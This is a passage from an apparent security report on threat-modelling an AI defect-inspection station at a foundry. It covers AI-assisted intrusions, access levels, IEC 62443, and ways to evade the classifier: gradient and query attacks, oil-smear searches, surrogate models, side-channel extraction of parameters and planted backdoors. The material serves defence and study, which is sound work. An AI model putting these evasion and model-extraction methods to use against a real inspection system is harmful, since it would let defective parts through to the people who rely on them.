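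Firewalls and divisions within the network slowed the models or blocked particular actions, though the models often found another way. In one run, a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The foundry could similarly require someone to turn a key at the station before the computer accepts a new threshold.

A government test supports the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with serious defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

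That network was entirely on the company's premises, with no cloud services, but the models started on a machine already attached to it. A badly configured router also gave them a better position than AISI had intended. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

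Industrial equipment can still be hard to attack, even with AI. The security company Forescout used AI to adapt an attack from one PLC model to another, which took eight and a half hours and about $536 in fees. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* describes dead ends and false leads that the researchers had to correct. They used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed, so this is weak evidence of what an attacker would find difficult today.

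There is less evidence from real intrusions. In May 2026 the security company Dragos described an attacker who used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector system as a way towards industrial equipment, but Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls. According to Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems*, Dragos advises fixing weak logins and default passwords, and watching the network for intruders who still get in. AI can speed up defenders too. PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, says its AI system took three hours to deal with a simulated attack of more than 100 steps on a water plant, when reconstructing such an attack would normally take weeks.

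None of these tests involved an image classifier, and all of them gave the AI a working path to its target. At a station with no network, an AI model running in a data centre can't try something, see it fail and try again. It can still help an attacker prepare a USB drive or study a stolen disk, and somebody on site could carry a weaker model on a laptop. So the foundry should assume that attackers have, or can cheaply rent, the skill to exploit any path they find. Distant attackers are then limited mainly by having no path to the station, so the foundry needs to know whether one exists.

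### How to check that a station is offline

An engineer first follows every cable from the computer, camera, lights and PLC to its other end and compares the result with the network drawing. The engineer should also look for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile-network routers. CISA similarly asks owners to keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them.

A network diagram can't show which connections the software attempts, so the engineer records the station's traffic for a week that includes a maintenance visit and lists every address the station contacted or tried to contact. The list includes blocked attempts to reach the internet, because they would succeed if someone later loosened the firewall. The engineer should also try to reach the station from the office network, with permission and outside production hours.

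Unplugging the station from the factory network for a shift is a cruder test, but it often reveals more. If a licence check fails or the part list disappears, the station was relying on a connection that somebody had forgotten.

Only the vendor can answer some questions. CISA notes that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need the internet to function, and that vendors may not disclose features that make outside connections. It advises owners to ask where the product's models are hosted, whether the product can run on the premises without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and which AI features the owner can turn off. Owners should also request a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, and put the vendor's answers in the contract.

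The foundry then lists every file that entered in the past year, with its date, source, carrier and purpose. For each one, it records a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. Comparing these hashes with those of the vendor's originals reveals files that were altered in transit, but not files that were already bad when the vendor sent them. The operating system's record of USB devices provides a second list to compare with the logbook. A clean record is good evidence that careless visitors didn't connect unlogged devices, but it is poor evidence about an administrator, who could have erased entries.

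A similar list covers what left the building, including image archives, backups, old disks and computers sent away for repair. For the imaginary foundry, the whole exercise might turn up this:

| Route | What the foundry believed | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
| Production database | The station only sends counts | It also reads part numbers |
| Integrator's mobile router | The integrator took it away after installation | It is still in the cabinet, with a working SIM card |
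| USB drives | Four uses, all for updates | 19 uses, of which the logbook explains 12 |
| Service laptops | Two visits | Three visits, one with no list of files |
| Image archive | All copies are on site | The integrator has two |

Everyone in this example described the station honestly. Each belief was probably true once, or true of the part of the system that the person knew.

Once the foundry has removed the router and traced the seven unexplained USB uses as far as it can, it can replace "the station is offline" with an entry that others could check: "On 1 December the station had one network cable, which leads through a firewall to the production database. It has no working radio. Files enter on two numbered drives or a service laptop, and the maintenance manager logs each one. The integrator holds two copies of the image archive and one of the model." The entry also needs an owner and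 an expiry date. Any service visit, new camera or change to the firewall should bring that date forward.

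## What can each person around the line reach and change?

A list of cables and drives shows how something could get into the station, but the foundry also needs to know who could put it there. Sorting people by what they can reach works better for this than sorting them by job title, because one shift operator may only ever press start while another may know the administrator password. This gives six access levels, and one person can hold several of them.

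For each level, the foundry needs to know what the person can read, what they can alter, for how long, and what trace they leave. *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) sorts attacks similarly, by which devices the attacker reaches, whether the attacker can read from them or write to them, and when the attack begins and ends. CISA also advises owners to manage who can view operational data and who can modify it.

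### The six access levels

Anyone who supplies or handles castings, including an outside supplier, a driver or the worker who loads the conveyor, has **part access**. They can read very little, though a supplier learns which of its castings were returned, and perhaps why. They can alter a casting's surface, and whoever loads the conveyor also decides how it lies. Each change matters only for the two seconds or so the casting is at the camera, but they can repeat it with every delivery. The casting, its stored image and its delivery note are all evidence, though nobody has much reason to check them if the station passed the casting.

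**Station access** means being able to touch the lights, lens, holder or cables. Cleaners and electricians have it, and so does every passer-by if the station has no cover. They can read the equipment labels and whatever is on the screen. They can dim a lamp, smear a lens, shift the holder a few millimetres or unplug the wire to the reject gate. The effect lasts until somebody cleans or adjusts the station, which could be an hour or several months later. No log records a smeared lens, but if the station stores a picture of every casting, an investigator can look for when the pictures became blurred.

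People with **operator access** use the station's screen, which shows verdicts and counts, usually pictures of rejected castings, and sometimes scores. They can change any setting the screen offers, which on the line that Maślanka and colleagues built included the tolerances and the part type. If they also correct wrong verdicts on the screen, their corrections may become training labels. A changed setting stays until someone resets it. The station can log the change, but if the whole shift shares one login, the log will show when the setting was changed but not who changed it.

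The foundry's technician and the integrator's service staff have **maintenance access**, which is the administrator account on the inspection computer. They can read and alter everything the computer stores, and a change lasts until somebody compares the files with good copies. They can also edit the logs that record their changes, so the foundry should send log entries to a second machine that they don't administer. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Lauren Blocker of the automation company Rockwell warns that unexpected changes can be a sign of a compromised system even when they come from a valid account, and suggests comparing them with other logs to tell maintenance from an attack. At the foundry, a threshold changed at three in the morning without a work order would justify a phone call to find out why.

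**Supply access** belongs to whoever provides training images, labels, models or updates, such as the integrator, a labelling contractor, or the publisher of a ready-made network the integrator started from. They can read the images they receive and change what they supply before it reaches the factory. The effect lasts as long as the model is in use, which may be years. Their involvement is recorded in an invoice and a dated file.

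**Possession** means holding the device or a copy of its disk, as a thief, a repair shop or a former employee with an old backup might. Unless the foundry encrypted the disk, they can read everything on it for as long as they like, but they can't change anything on the line. The foundry will notice a missing computer by morning, but copying a backup may leave no trace, and the foundry can't take the copy back.

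This table shows what each level can change without help from another level:

| Asset | Part | Station | Operator | Maintenance | Supply | Possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part surface | Yes | While the part is in the holder | No | No | No | No |
| Optics | No | Yes | No | Only settings that software controls | No | No |
| Image | Through the part | Through the optics or cable | No | Yes | Through an update | No |
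| Threshold | No | No | Within the screen's limits | Yes | Through an update | No |
| Model file | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training labels | No | No | If the screen collects them | Those stored on site | Yes | No |
| Reject signal | No | At the wire or gate | No | Yes | Through an update | No |
| Records | No | No | Only entries made on the screen | Yes | Through an update | No |

### Four people at the foundry

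Suppose that in busy months the foundry buys some castings from another company and inspects them on the same line. Four of the people around the station then look like this:

| Person | Access levels | Can read | Can change | For how long | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casting supplier | Part | Which of its castings came back | The surface of its castings, and which ones it ships together | Until a casting has passed the camera, then again with the next delivery | Delivery notes, stored images, the castings |
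| Shift operator | Part, station, operator | Verdicts, counts, pictures of rejects | Castings on the conveyor, lights, lens, tolerances, part type | Eight hours a day, and settings stay changed afterwards | A log entry under a shared login, and no entry for the lens |
| Vision integrator | Supply, possession, and maintenance during visits | The model, its settings, the image archive | Models, labels and software before delivery, and anything on the computer during a visit | Until the next model, perhaps years | Contracts, update files, the visit log |
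| Cleaner | Station | The screen, if someone left it on | Lights, lens, holder, cables | Twenty minutes a night, with effects that last until someone notices | A door badge, and a jump in the next morning's images |

The integrator has possession of the model and the image archive because it kept copies of both after installing the station. CISA recommends that owners agree on roles and responsibilities with manufacturers, suppliers and integrators. The foundry's agreement with the integrator should specify when it will delete its copies.

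The cleaner's row depends on whether the computer's cabinet is locked. If it isn't, the cleaner could carry off the disk, which adds possession to the row, or plug in a USB drive. The operator's row is the most worrying because insiders have often been the ones to defeat quality control. An operator can oil a casting, tilt a lamp and loosen a tolerance in the same shift without help.

### What the equipment really allows

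The rows above describe what each person is supposed to be able to do. The security company Nozomi Networks tested a Cognex camera used for part inspection. Its software had three kinds of user: "full" users, who can do everything, "protected" users, who have limited functions, and "locked" users, who can't operate anything. A protected user isn't allowed to create accounts, but the researchers found a way for one to create an administrator account and take full control. An operator who knew the method could therefore get maintenance access to that camera.

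GCVE's *CVE-2025-52873* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws, reports that a protected user could change network settings, which contradicts the security model in the product's manual. A table that the foundry based on the manual would therefore have been wrong.

Nozomi Networks also found that any user of the computer that manages the camera could edit a folder of saved camera jobs. Someone without a camera account could alter a job and wait for an administrator to restore it. Cognex calls the product a legacy system and plans no patches, so owners have to protect it by other means or replace it. Nozomi sells monitoring for such equipment, but CISA published its own advisory on the flaws, and Cognex confirmed which devices they affect.

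Traces can be wrong too. CISA warned in a separate advisory that attackers could change the operator password on another Cognex camera and falsify its password logs. To test the foundry's own station, an engineer could log in to a spare unit as an operator, try each action the table rules out, and note which ones work. The engineer should also check whether the log recorded the actions correctly.

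### Why the levels are not a ladder

Knowledge of the model and control over its inputs are separate, so the six levels, from parts handlers to administrators, can't be ranked simply from weak to strong, and a defence against the top level may not cover the others. The casting supplier may know nothing about the model and still choose every input the station receives from its deliveries. A thief with a copied disk has complete knowledge of the model but can't move any castings.

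Rothstein-Morris, Sun and Chattopadhyay (2019), in *Systematic Classification of Attackers via Bounded Model Checking*, give a precise version of this. They study digital circuits and define an attacker as the set of components that the attacker can change. One attacker is less capable than another only if everything in the smaller set is also in the larger one:

A is less capable than B if A ⊂ B

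If each attacker controls something that the other doesn't, neither ranks above the other. For example, a cleaner controls the lens, and a remote administrator controls the model file.

Rothstein-Morris and colleagues separately rank attackers by power, meaning which of the system's requirements an attacker can break. In their small example, an attacker who controls one gate in the circuit can break all three requirements, the same as an attacker who controls every component. The wire to the reject gate is a similar component in the foundry. Parts pass by default, so a cleaner who unplugs the wire can ship every defective casting in the shift, and an administrator could ship no more. But the cleaner can't falsify the records, which would show about 423 rejects while the reject bin was empty. The researchers suggest that designers may want to give priority to attackers who control little but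 can do as much damage as those who control more. By that rule, covering the wire should come before many of the more elaborate defences.

Their method only partly applies here. They leave out attackers who only choose the circuit's inputs, because a circuit meets a requirement only if it does so for every possible input, so choosing the inputs doesn't help an attacker. Nobody can check an image classifier against every possible picture, and the foundry's classifier already passes about six defective castings a shift without any attack. The supplier's control over inputs is therefore a significant advantage, even though their analysis would leave it out.

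Ranking the levels by budget doesn't work either. *An Attacker Modeling Framework for the Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2020) rates attackers separately on access, finances, knowledge, manpower, motivation and tools. In its worked example, the insider has a budget of 100 and the nation state 100,000, but only the insider is on site. The numbers are only illustrative, but a state might have to spend much of its budget to get as close to the foundry's lens as the cleaner does every night.

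### When two people's access combines

Suppose a thief copies the station's disk and sells the copy to the casting supplier. The supplier could photograph a cracked casting, run the picture through the copied model, alter the casting's surface and try again until the model passes the casting. It could then ship castings altered in the same way, without either of them needing further access to the station.

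The thief can change nothing on the line and the supplier can change part surfaces, so together they can still change only part surfaces, but they can combine what they know. Vassilev and colleagues say more generally that even attackers who can't modify the data, code or parameters may need access to them for stronger attacks. When the foundry combines two rows of its table, it therefore has to combine the "can read" cells as well as the "can change" cells.

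The disk doesn't give the pair the station's lamp or lens, so the supplier's photographs will differ from the station's, and an alteration that works on the copy may fail on the line. The stolen image archive helps because it shows how castings look through the station's camera.

Other combinations need the two people to act at different times. With a backdoor, a labelling contractor could plant the hidden behaviour and a parts handler could show the trigger to the camera months later. One person can also combine two levels by changing jobs. For example, a technician who leaves the integrator with a backup and joins the casting supplier has both possession and part access.

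The second person may not know about the attack. If a cleaner tilts a lamp and an honest operator loosens the tolerance to stop the false rejects, the only logged change has an innocent explanation. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes attackers who combine physical and computer access as hard to detect and locate, because people often confuse their attacks with faults. Here the tilted lamp is a real fault, and the crew might straighten it and stop looking, leaving the tolerance loose.

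Six levels make 15 possible pairs. The foundry can set aside pairs in which one person gains nothing from the other, such as an administrator and an operator who both work at the same computer. Pairs deserve attention when one person has knowledge and the other has access, or when a change by one prompts a change by the other. Conspiring adds risk for the attackers because either person may talk, but the cheating at Daihatsu stayed hidden for more than thirty years.

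### How IEC 62443 describes the same station

Many factories already have a security plan based on IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The plan starts by dividing the system into zones and conduits. IEC describes a zone as assets grouped by risk, and a conduit as the communication between zones. Part 3-2 of the standard, IEC (2020), requires the owner to make this division, assess the risk and set a target security level for each zone and conduit, and document the resulting requirements.

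*Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) gives some basic rules for dividing a system into zones and conduits. Every piece of hardware and software goes into a zone or a conduit, the same security requirements apply throughout a zone, and at least one conduit connects the system with its surroundings. The foundry might put the camera, lights, inspection computer and PLC in one zone and the production database in another. The network cable between them is a conduit, and the foundry can treat the numbered USB drives and the service laptop as conduits too.

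The security levels grade the attacker whom a zone or conduit should withstand. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) gives the wording for levels 2 to 4, and Braband adds level 1:

| Level | Protects against | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or unintended violations | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional violations by simple means | Few | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional violations by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
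| 4 | Intentional violations by sophisticated means | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

A zone can have a different level for each of seven groups of requirements, such as user identification, system integrity and data confidentiality. Each group can have one of four levels or "no requirement", so Braband counts 5⁷, or 78,125, possible assignments. The foundry could set a higher level for integrity than for confidentiality, since a changed threshold would probably harm it more than a leaked one.

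These levels help decide how strong a password, firewall or update check has to be. They also help a foundry avoid buying protection against a foreign intelligence service while the screen still has a shared login. But the distinction between levels 2 and 3 depends partly on control-system skills being rare, and Booz Allen's tests suggest that an attacker can now get much of that skill from an AI model.

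The bigger difficulty is that the default levels depend only on the attacker's capability, as Braband points out, and not on where the attacker stands. A German railway guideline that Braband describes does take location into account. It derives a preliminary level from resources and know-how, then lowers it by one if the attacker must be on site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if it could do little damage to safety. The reduction is never more than one level:

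final level = preliminary level − 1, if at least one of these applies

An operator with few resources who knows the station well gets a preliminary level of 3, which drops to 2 because the operator has to be on site. A remote criminal with moderate resources and the same knowledge also starts at 3, and stays there if the attack is untraceable and could endanger people. The rule makes sense for a stranger who would have to climb a fence to reach the tracks. For the foundry, it ranks the two in the wrong order, because the operator is at the station every day and the criminal may have no way to reach it. Braband remarks that factories are usually well protected physically, but this protection still lets in staff and deliveries.

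### The input that needs no login

Neither version of the levels covers a camera that takes input from anyone who handles a part. Part 3-3 of the standard, IEC (2013), includes requirements for identifying human users, software processes and devices, and for controlling portable devices. A casting is none of these, but like a USB drive it carries outside information into the computer. The station can check that an image has the right size and came from the right camera, but a picture of an oiled casting will pass both checks. A supplier needs only a rag and some oil to prepare such a casting, so the differences in resources and skills between level 2 and level 4 hardly matter.

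Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, which helps write these standards, told Food Engineering that a company following them should have little risk from AI built into its equipment, because zones and conduits block any communication the owner hasn't explicitly allowed. This is a good argument about an AI system sending data out of the factory, but it doesn't apply to the camera's input, because the foundry explicitly allows every casting to pass in front of the lens.

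Rocchetto and Tippenhauer (2016), in *CPDY*, found the same blind spot in a standard method of security analysis, which assumes an attacker who controls the whole network but can't break encryption. They modelled part of a real water-treatment testbed, with the attacker trying to make a tank overflow. When the valve and pump received commands over the network, the analysis found that the attacker could succeed by dropping the messages. When the local controller ran the valve and pump directly, the analysis found no attack, although somebody standing beside the tank could have turned a valve by hand. The researchers fixed this by adding rules for physical actions, some of which require the attacker to be close enough to touch the equipment.

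The foundry can make a similar correction by adding the camera view to its drawing as a conduit, with the note "Anyone who handles a casting can send an image through this conduit, and the station cannot identify them." The foundry can't protect this conduit with a password, but it can store the supplier's batch number with each image and use it to trace a later complaint to a delivery and the people who handled it.

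## How much does the attacker know, and how many tries do they get?

A supplier who wants to get a cracked casting past the classifier by smearing oil on it has to find out where to put the oil. A smear over the crack may hide it, or it may leave a shiny patch that the classifier scores as a worse defect. How quickly the supplier finds an alteration that works depends on what they can learn about the model and how many castings they can try.

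### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. Together these responses form the gradient. The attacker moves every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the score, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the score falls below the operating threshold:

new image = old image − step size × sign of the gradient

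*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used between 100 and 10,000 of these steps to break published defences. The result is an altered picture, and the attacker still has to reproduce the alteration on a casting.

A score-only attacker sees a number for each casting but not the parameters. They can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel and watching the score:

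response to one pixel ≈ (new score − old score) ÷ change in brightness

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Testing each one separately on the foundry's line would take 50,176 castings and almost 28 hours for a single step. Practical attacks need far fewer tries because they change many pixels at once and accept a rougher estimate.

A verdict-only attacker sees only whether each casting passes. They learn very little from a change if the casting fails both before and after it, so it helps to start with an alteration heavy enough to pass and then reduce it. Suppose a cracked casting passes with a thick smear of oil but fails without it. The attacker can find the thinnest smear that works, to within a thousandth of the original thickness, in ten tries by repeatedly halving the range between a thickness that fails and one that passes. This assumes that more oil always helps. The search takes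 much longer if the attacker also has to find the right position and shape.

A no-feedback attacker never learns what the station decided, so they must either guess at an alteration or develop one on a surrogate model and hope it transfers to the real one.

| Attacker | Who it could be at the foundry | How they look for an alteration |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The integrator, the technician, a thief with the disk | Calculate it from the parameters |
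| Score-only | An operator whose screen shows scores | Make changes and keep those that lower the score |
| Verdict-only | Anyone who can see the reject gate, or a supplier who gets castings back days later | Start from something that passes and reduce it |
| No feedback | A supplier who never hears about rejects | Rehearse on a surrogate, or guess |

The foundry can partly control which row an attacker belongs in. If it removes the scores from the screen, the operator becomes a verdict-only attacker. If it melts down rejected castings and sends the supplier only a monthly total, the supplier can't easily tell which smear worked.

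### What 10,000 tries cost on the line

Researchers call each try a query and often judge an attack by how many queries it needs. At the foundry, 10,000 queries mean 10,000 castings in front of the camera:

10,000 castings ÷ 30 per minute = 333 minutes, or about 5.6 hours

At one casting every two seconds, 10,000 tries take more than two-thirds of a shift. This assumes the attacker always has the next casting ready, but in a step-by-step search each alteration depends on the last verdict, so the castings cannot be altered in advance. If wiping and re-oiling a casting takes a minute, 10,000 tries take 167 hours, or 21 shifts.

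If the attacker managed thirty tries a minute and half of them failed, the reject bin would receive 900 castings an hour instead of the usual 53, and somebody would probably notice.

A supplier can work more discreetly by testing many alterations at once. If it puts a different oil smear on each of 500 castings and marks each casting, a single delivery yields up to 500 answers. Twenty weekly deliveries would yield up to 10,000 in about five months. However, many castings would be returned, and the customer may start asking about the oil.

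Many attacks need far fewer tries. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier survey to find the smallest number of queries needed in each of 11 papers on black-box evasion. That number was below 100 in two papers, between 100 and 1,000 in eight, and higher in one. At the foundry's pace, 1,000 queries take 33 minutes.

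These numbers are probably too low for a real line. A casting lies a little differently at each pass, so its score can vary in a way that a digital picture's does not, and the attacker may have to repeat a try to be sure of the answer. A query attack also normally finds an alteration for only one picture, so an attacker with 40 cracked castings would need 40 searches unless the same alteration works on all of them.

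Somebody with a rag, however, chooses only roughly where the smear goes and how big it is, rather than 50,176 pixel values. Ten positions across, ten along and ten sizes give 1,000 combinations, which again take 33 minutes to try. The slow line therefore protects well against a finely tuned pattern but poorly against a crude one.

An attacker with a stolen copy of the model no longer faces this limit. A laptop that classifies 50 pictures a second can test 10,000 in three minutes and 20 seconds, without adding anything to the foundry's reject bin. Someone who can load picture files onto the inspection computer also avoids the two-second wait, but that person has maintenance access and could copy the model instead.

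### Getting a copy, or something close to one

The attacker's simplest source of information is a disk image or a backup. It contains the model, the preprocessing settings, the threshold and any rules. The attacker needs all of them, because an alteration that lowers the model's score may still fail a rule about the number of marks. Disk encryption stops a thief who removes the disk from a switched-off computer, but it doesn't stop an administrator who copies files while the station is running, or protect the backup in the integrator's office. Even an old backup could be useful, because a model retrained on similar pictures may well make similar mistakes.

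Without a copy, the attacker can train a substitute. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers that do this to image classifiers. The papers judge a substitute by its accuracy on the original task, by its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the real model, and by its transferability:

transferability = alterations that fool both models ÷ alterations that fool the substitute

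Fidelity would be as misleading as accuracy at the foundry, because a substitute that passed every casting would agree with the station 97% of the time. An evasion attacker cares about transferability, but the foundry can't take a typical value from the research because the papers allowed such different changes to the image. The largest allowed change to a pixel ranged from 1% to 90% of the brightness scale across the 12 papers that reported it, and bigger changes generally transfer more easily.

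Training a substitute usually takes many labelled pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues list query budgets from under 10,000 to more than a million. The station's image archive could replace most of these queries. A one-terabyte drive holds about 760,000 of the foundry's pictures, and if the station stores its verdicts with them, every picture already has a label. The attacker wouldn't have to put any parts in front of the camera, although only about 15,000 of the pictures would show defective castings.

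The attacker may also not have to train the surrogate from scratch. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of practitioners said they fine-tune a third party's model, meaning they train it further on their own data. If the integrator did this with a public network and the attacker guesses which one, the surrogate starts with the same parameters as the real model did. Oliynyk and colleagues note that a pretrained starting point can make a surrogate better, but that papers often omit whether they used one, so it is hard to tell how much pretraining helps.

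Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, studied a detector in which even the final network is public, because it is DINOv2, a vision network anyone can download, with its parameters unchanged. The network divides a picture into 1,024 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The detector compares these descriptions with a memory bank of patch descriptions from a few pictures of good parts. A patch that resembles nothing in the bank gets a high score, and the part's score is the average of the highest 1% of its patch scores.

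An attacker still needs much more than the download. Khan and Krawczyk's attacker knows the network, the preprocessing, the scoring rule, the memory bank and the exact outline of the defect in the picture they want to alter. They also use 50 further pictures of good parts to train a small network that imitates the scoring, because the search for the nearest match gives too noisy a gradient to follow. With all this, they could make defective parts mostly score lower than good ones by changing pixels so slightly that the picture looked much the same.

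The foundry's integrator could assemble everything on that list. The casting supplier has the public network and plenty of good castings to photograph, but lacks the memory bank and the station's camera and lights. Khan and Krawczyk didn't test an attacker who has to approximate the memory bank, and they altered only digital pictures, so the foundry can't judge from their result how well the supplier would do.

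### Reading the parameters off the chip

Some devices encrypt the stored model and keep the key inside the hardware. However, the chip still uses the parameters for every picture, and its electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used these emissions to extract parameters from two Nvidia Jetson devices, small computers that run neural networks in products such as cameras and drones. Their attack recovers the parameters a few at a time, and in the simplest case one by one. To process an image, the chip repeatedly multiplies a parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum:

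new sum = old sum + parameter × input

If the attacker knows the old running sum and the input, they can try every plausible value of the parameter, about 35,000 for a 16-bit number. For each value, they predict how many bits in the chip would change, then compare the predictions with measurements over a great many images. The value that matches best is probably the right one. The attacker can use it to calculate the next running sum and move on to the next parameter.

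The attacker has to open the device, remove its heat sink and place a probe close to the chip or to nearby components. They must know the network's architecture and the input images, and for 8-bit parameters they must be able to choose those images. Horvath and colleagues also rehearsed on an identical device.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Measurements needed | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |
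| Time to collect them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) reports around 15 million measurements for the ten-day attack. The original paper gives an upper bound of 20 million, because some parameters needed many more measurements than others.

Each measurement requires the chip to process an image. At thirty castings a minute, 20 million images would take 463 days without a break, so nobody could do this during production without being noticed. The attacker has to take the computer away and feed it images much faster. The foundry would notice within minutes if its only inspection computer were gone, but it might not notice a missing spare, or suspect anything if a repair took two weeks.

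The attack is also far from recovering a whole model. Horvath and colleagues recovered 9,564 parameters, which would be about a thousandth of a ten-million-parameter model, and those parameters were randomly chosen rather than trained. After the measurements, each 16-bit parameter took about six minutes to work out. At that rate, one machine would need about 114 years to work out ten million, though many machines could share the work. The researchers said they lacked the computing resources to extract a full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

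Three of them later worked on *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which gives reasons for doubt. The study simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements, who still needed 5,000 of them to get a working copy of a simple eight-layer network and 20,000 for an eleven-layer one. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, 200,000 weren't enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million measurements.

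Rounding is one reason a network's parameters are hard to recover. In the 16-bit format, the next number after 8 is about 8.008, so if the running sum is 8 and the chip adds 0.001 or 0.003, the result is still 8. The attacker can't tell apart the parameters that produced those two amounts. The numbers inside a network also vary less from image to image in its deeper layers, which leaves the attacker less to compare. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device.

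An evasion attacker doesn't need every parameter to be exact. Qaiss and colleagues found that an approximate copy takes far fewer measurements than an exact one and may be good enough to serve as a surrogate. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) note that some developers adapt a public network with LoRA, a method that changes only a small part of it, so an attacker who has the public network needs to extract only that part. The paper's demonstration on the Jetson Orin Nano used a network of just two layers.

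*No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes one defence for existing hardware, in which the device switches at random between several trained versions of each layer. This makes the measurements harder to interpret. Accuracy changed by less than 1% in the paper's tests, but even a change that small could mean many more escapes, so an engineer would have to check which castings the new errors affect. For most factories, locking up the backups is a better place to start, because an attacker can copy one in minutes without a laboratory.

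### How much knowledge to assume

Athalye and colleagues argue that any compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. They also object to artificial limits on computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

The strictness comes from Athalye and colleagues' experience examining nine defences from a 2018 conference, all of which had claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on making the gradient hard to use, often unintentionally. Athalye and colleagues got around this and broke six completely and one partly.

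The advice only partly fits a foundry, because Athalye and colleagues were judging general-purpose defences, while the foundry has to describe one particular station. The foundry can safely assume that the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm, since the integrator's staff know both and the underlying network may be public. Query access on the line is more limited, because the conveyor allows two seconds per casting and an attacker can't speed it up. A threat model can therefore limit the number of tries on the line, but it has no good reason to limit the number on an attacker's own laptop.

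Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could access in their systems. They concluded that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice. Outsiders could access both the model and its inputs, as white-box evasion requires, in only 4.1% of cases, or about 11 respondents. They had the access needed for black-box evasion in 34.6% of cases. Outsiders could make no queries in 36.5% of cases, fewer than 100 in about 16%, and an unlimited number in about another 16%. Another 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs without seeing any output, as with the foundry's no-feedback supplier.

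This is useful evidence that many published attacks assume access that few outsiders have, but it is less informative about factories. The respondents came from many industries, including healthcare and cybersecurity, and the researchers found them through personal contacts, social media and online communities. About a fifth didn't answer the question about queries. Most importantly, the percentages cover only third parties, not employees or clients. The 4.1% therefore excludes insiders, such as a technician with the administrator password, who have the longest record of defeating quality control.

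Relying on secrecy is also a problem, even where the foundry has it today, because the station works exactly as before after somebody copies a backup. An attacker who could see only verdicts on Monday may have the parameters on Tuesday, and the foundry would see no sign on the line that its threat model needs updating. It can change a leaked password in a minute, but replacing a leaked model means training a new one, and the old model may still be a good surrogate for the new one. Grosse and colleagues warn that their respondents could report only the access they knew about. They add that a security assessment shouldn't depend on settings that somebody can easily change, such as a limit on queries.

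The two positions are easier to reconcile in a test than in an argument. The foundry can first test an attacker who has everything, then take away knowledge and tries and measure how much the attack suffers. Oliynyk and colleagues make a similar distinction for model theft, where attacks that assume a lot of knowledge are better for finding a defence's worst case, and attacks that succeed with little are the more serious threat. With the 49 defective castings that the station normally catches, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

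| What the attacker has | Castings that pass, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| The current model, with unlimited tries on the copy | 40 |
| Last year's model from a backup | 27 |
| A surrogate built from a public network and the attacker's own photographs | 11 |
| Verdicts only, with 1,000 tries on the line | 8 |

Here, an attacker with only a homemade surrogate gets 11 of 49 castings through, compared with 40 for an attacker who has the model, so keeping the model secret stops 29. More than half of that benefit would disappear if an attacker got last year's backup. The foundry therefore has a reason to spend money on protecting old backups, which it couldn't have learned from the white-box result alone. These figures are rough because there are so few castings, and 11 out of 49 is consistent with a true success rate from about 13% to 36%.

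The order of the rows also helps check the test. An attacker with the current model can do anything that a verdict-only attacker can, so if the verdict-only attack does better, the tester probably ran the white-box attack badly. Athalye and colleagues used this sign to spot a weak evaluation. Against one defence, alterations made on a different model did more damage than the white-box attack its inventors had tried, and Athalye and colleagues then wrote a better white-box attack that did far more damage than either.

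## Which attacks can come through the part, the light or the lens?

An attacker with a perfect copy of the model still has to get an alteration in front of the camera. Someone has to reproduce a computed pattern in oil, paint or light, which the station's lens and camera then turn back into pixels. A lot can go wrong in these conversions, and most research on inspection images skips them by changing the digital image directly.

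### Evasion as a search

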